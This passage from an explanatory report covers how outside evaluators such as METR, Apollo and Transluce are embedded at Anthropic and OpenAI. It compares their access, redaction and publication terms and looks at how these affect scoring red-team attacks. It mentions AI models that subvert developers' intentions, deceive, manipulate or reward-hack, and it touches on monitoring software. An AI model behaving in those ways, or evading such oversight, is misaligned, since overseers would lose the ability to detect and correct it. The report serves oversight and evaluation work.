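Internal documents can show how close a result came to a limit. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two, and that it described this estimate as more likely too high than too low but a true factor above two as plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the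 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The bank could mislead its board in a similar way by reporting "fewer than five serious successes" when assessors had found four and argued over a fifth.

Interviews are useful but can produce inflated estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures can be right, since the first describes people's own work and the second describes the models' progress, but an assessor who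 had only the interviews might have expected progress to speed up much more.

Evidence can also be missing even when no one has refused to provide it. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. According to Reuters, they needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. If they had left after two days, they would have drawn conclusions without large parts of the record.

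Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for how thorough an audit is, ranging from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A much narrower check can be enough if outsiders only complement the developer's own safety work, as the Frontier Model Forum intends. How thorough the audit should be depends on the claim being checked. An assessor can read the logs to verify that 45 of 900 attacks succeeded, but would need far more access to verify that the company had not hidden worse results.

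### Anthropic's three tiers

Reuters describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is working under these terms as it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Middle-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Top-tier evaluators also get access similar to an employee's, and so far only METR is in this tier.

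METR's six people have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The employees may not share customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

Anthropic has given up its veto and can now require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed.

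If an assessor in the lowest tier found that 5% of attacks succeeded, Anthropic could veto publication of that figure. Under METR's terms, it could redact an architectural detail from a transcript but could not suppress the figure merely because it was embarrassing.

Anthropic says that evaluators of frontier models should be free to publish their observations without prior restrictions. Its terms with SecureBio don't meet that standard. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and the two sides establish a relationship. If a new evaluator misread a log, Anthropic could correct the error by commenting on a draft. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review.

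### What Anthropic removed from METR's reports

A company's formal rights don't predict how much it will redact. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal risk report.

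Two weeks later, METR published the result of a deeper investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

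Readers therefore get a result they can only partly check. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. METR also lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know which evidence is missing but not what it contains.

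Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what caused the acceleration would be commercially harmful and help others go faster. He also said that this work was separate from the embedded evaluation programme, so the report is not a test of the narrower redaction rights Anthropic announced in October.

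An assessor who has read the unredacted evidence can at least judge the company's reasons for redacting parts of it. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6. METR (2026) read the unredacted report and assessed the redactions against set criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with the stated reasons. In a red-teaming report, the assessor could also state how many successes depend on redacted evidence. If the company redacts the transcripts of 31 out of 45 successes, readers can check 14 and have to trust the assessor on the rest.

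### OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research

OpenAI's four arrangements, announced on 16 November 2026, have different terms. Apollo will send six people for four months to examine four claims, which thezvi quotes: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests and red teaming do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about red teaming is closest to the work of the bank's assessors, because someone has to decide which transcripts show subversion.

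Apollo can examine relevant code, datasets and training runs, and query checkpoints. But OpenAI limits this access to agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The company may also withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

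OpenAI chooses the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If someone OpenAI has not chosen approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports.

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless it establishes the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. If OpenAI declines to confirm them, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but again not just because a finding is unfavourable.

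### OpenAI's agreement with Transluce

Starting in early December, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts. Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access.

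OpenAI has to approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It pays for computing and provides equipment and workspace, but Transluce accepts no fee. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

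Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, though the board committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

### METR and Goodfire at OpenAI

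OpenAI describes METR's role largely as a plan. METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It would have access to checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and would set its own priorities within the agreed access. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring software.

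This is less than METR wanted. On 14 October, it had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. Its proposal for alignment assessments went further. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes METR as saying that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions, including access to training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its planned assessment was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

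Goodfire's analysis is meant to help monitor training, find faults and improve alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal may indicate independence, but Goodfire's owners could still change their minds, and a possible buyer is an awkward client for an assessor.

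### How the terms compare

A dash marks an unconfirmed term.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI's alignment tests | One training run, monitoring software | Model internals during training |
| Team | Six people | Six people | – | – | – |
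| Duration | – | Four months | Six weeks | – | – |
| Staff contact | Open, except on excluded subjects | Employees approved by OpenAI | – | – | – |
| Publishing what staff say | – | Needs attestation or independent proof | – | – | – |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | – | – |
| Reporting | Public, without a veto | Two public reports | Public on released models, complete findings to a board committee | – | Mainly to OpenAI's researchers, some public |

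### What these terms would mean for scoring attacks

If a company limits which models and periods an assessor can examine, she could miss successful attacks. An assessor who sees only the logs from March, for example, cannot score an attack from April, however serious it was. She should publish the dates and model versions she examined next to the attack success rate, so that nobody reads it as a rate for the whole company.

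The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could have a larger effect. Suppose assessors score 500 attempts on a released model and find 10 successes (2%), then score 500 on an internal model and find 60 (12%). Under Transluce's terms, the public would see only the 2%, while the board committee would see both. The 2% figure may be enough for a decision about the released model, but the public would learn little from it about the risk inside the company, where employees and other AI systems may already use the internal model.

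Limiting an assessor to approved contacts is a bigger problem when she doesn't know what has gone wrong than when she only needs a log entry explained, which any competent engineer can do. The engineer who noticed a broken filter may not be on the list, and the assessor would not know to ask for him. She could ask for people by role instead of by name, such as whoever was on call when the attacks took place.

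Asking the company to attest to what its staff say can keep an assessor from publishing gossip or a misunderstanding, but the company can choose to confirm only the claims that help it. Suppose an engineer tells her that the exercise used a stricter filter than customers get, so the measured attack success rate of 5% is probably too low. The company can refuse to confirm this. If another engineer says that a filter was off for an hour, which would make the rate too high, the company has an incentive to confirm it. The assessor should therefore look for configuration records that settle both questions, and publish every attestation request with the company's answer.

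Goodfire's arrangement would suit an exercise meant to find and fix weaknesses, but it would be a poor model for one that has to convince outsiders, because the company's own researchers are the main audience.

### The dispute over OpenAI's pledge

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR reports that many AI safety researchers think the November programme falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks employees help outsiders find their blind spots, which is difficult if the company chooses the employees.

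OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not already on the list and can request formal statements about things they learn informally. According to the company's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors would get some of the same resources as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

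The published terms support the critics who say OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge. An employee does not normally need permission to discuss work with a colleague, and Transluce says its access is not employee-like. But narrower access can still be valuable. Apollo can inspect training runs and checkpoints that are unavailable through the public product. thezvi considers the four assessors good choices, even though he thinks OpenAI has not kept the pledge.

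Anthropic and OpenAI both worry about trade secrets. Their leaders said in September that evaluators should have editorial freedom, but according to two people who spoke to Reuters, the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic said the Reuters report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve evaluators' entire reports and said evaluators could disclose major redactions.

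The worry about leaks is reasonable, because a training method that explains a model's dangerous behaviour may also be valuable to a competitor. But some of the proposed protections would interfere with scoring. The companies and evaluators discussed having employees watch embedded teams work. In a red-teaming exercise, an employee could see which attempts the assessors were about to score as successes and start disputing them before the scores were final. The company could instead reduce the risk of leaks by having assessors work on company computers, without an observer.

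Assessors' dependence on access can influence their report even if the company demands no changes. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. This concern shaped some of their wording and redactions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but stood by their findings. The researchers' open letter of September calls for protection from retaliation, broad access and independent control of findings. The White House Accord does not specify how companies should arrange independent evaluation.

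### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Both groups read internal records and question staff, but bank examiners have more authority. They work for a public regulator that can legally order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot choose a friendlier regulator or end the supervision. METR can publish a warning but cannot order changes. Anthropic chose METR, decided what to exclude and can stop inviting it.

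METR has one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports usually stay confidential. If METR finds a serious problem, it can tell the public without waiting for a regulator to act.

The comparison is also weak on staffing. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the material.

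Six people working 40 hours each could read about 2,400 logs in a week at six minutes per log, if they did nothing else. A random sample of that size would have a 91% chance of including a failure that occurs in one log in 1,000, but only about a 2% chance of including one that occurs in one log in 100,000. To find the rarer failure, the team would have to search for it deliberately or learn about it from an employee.
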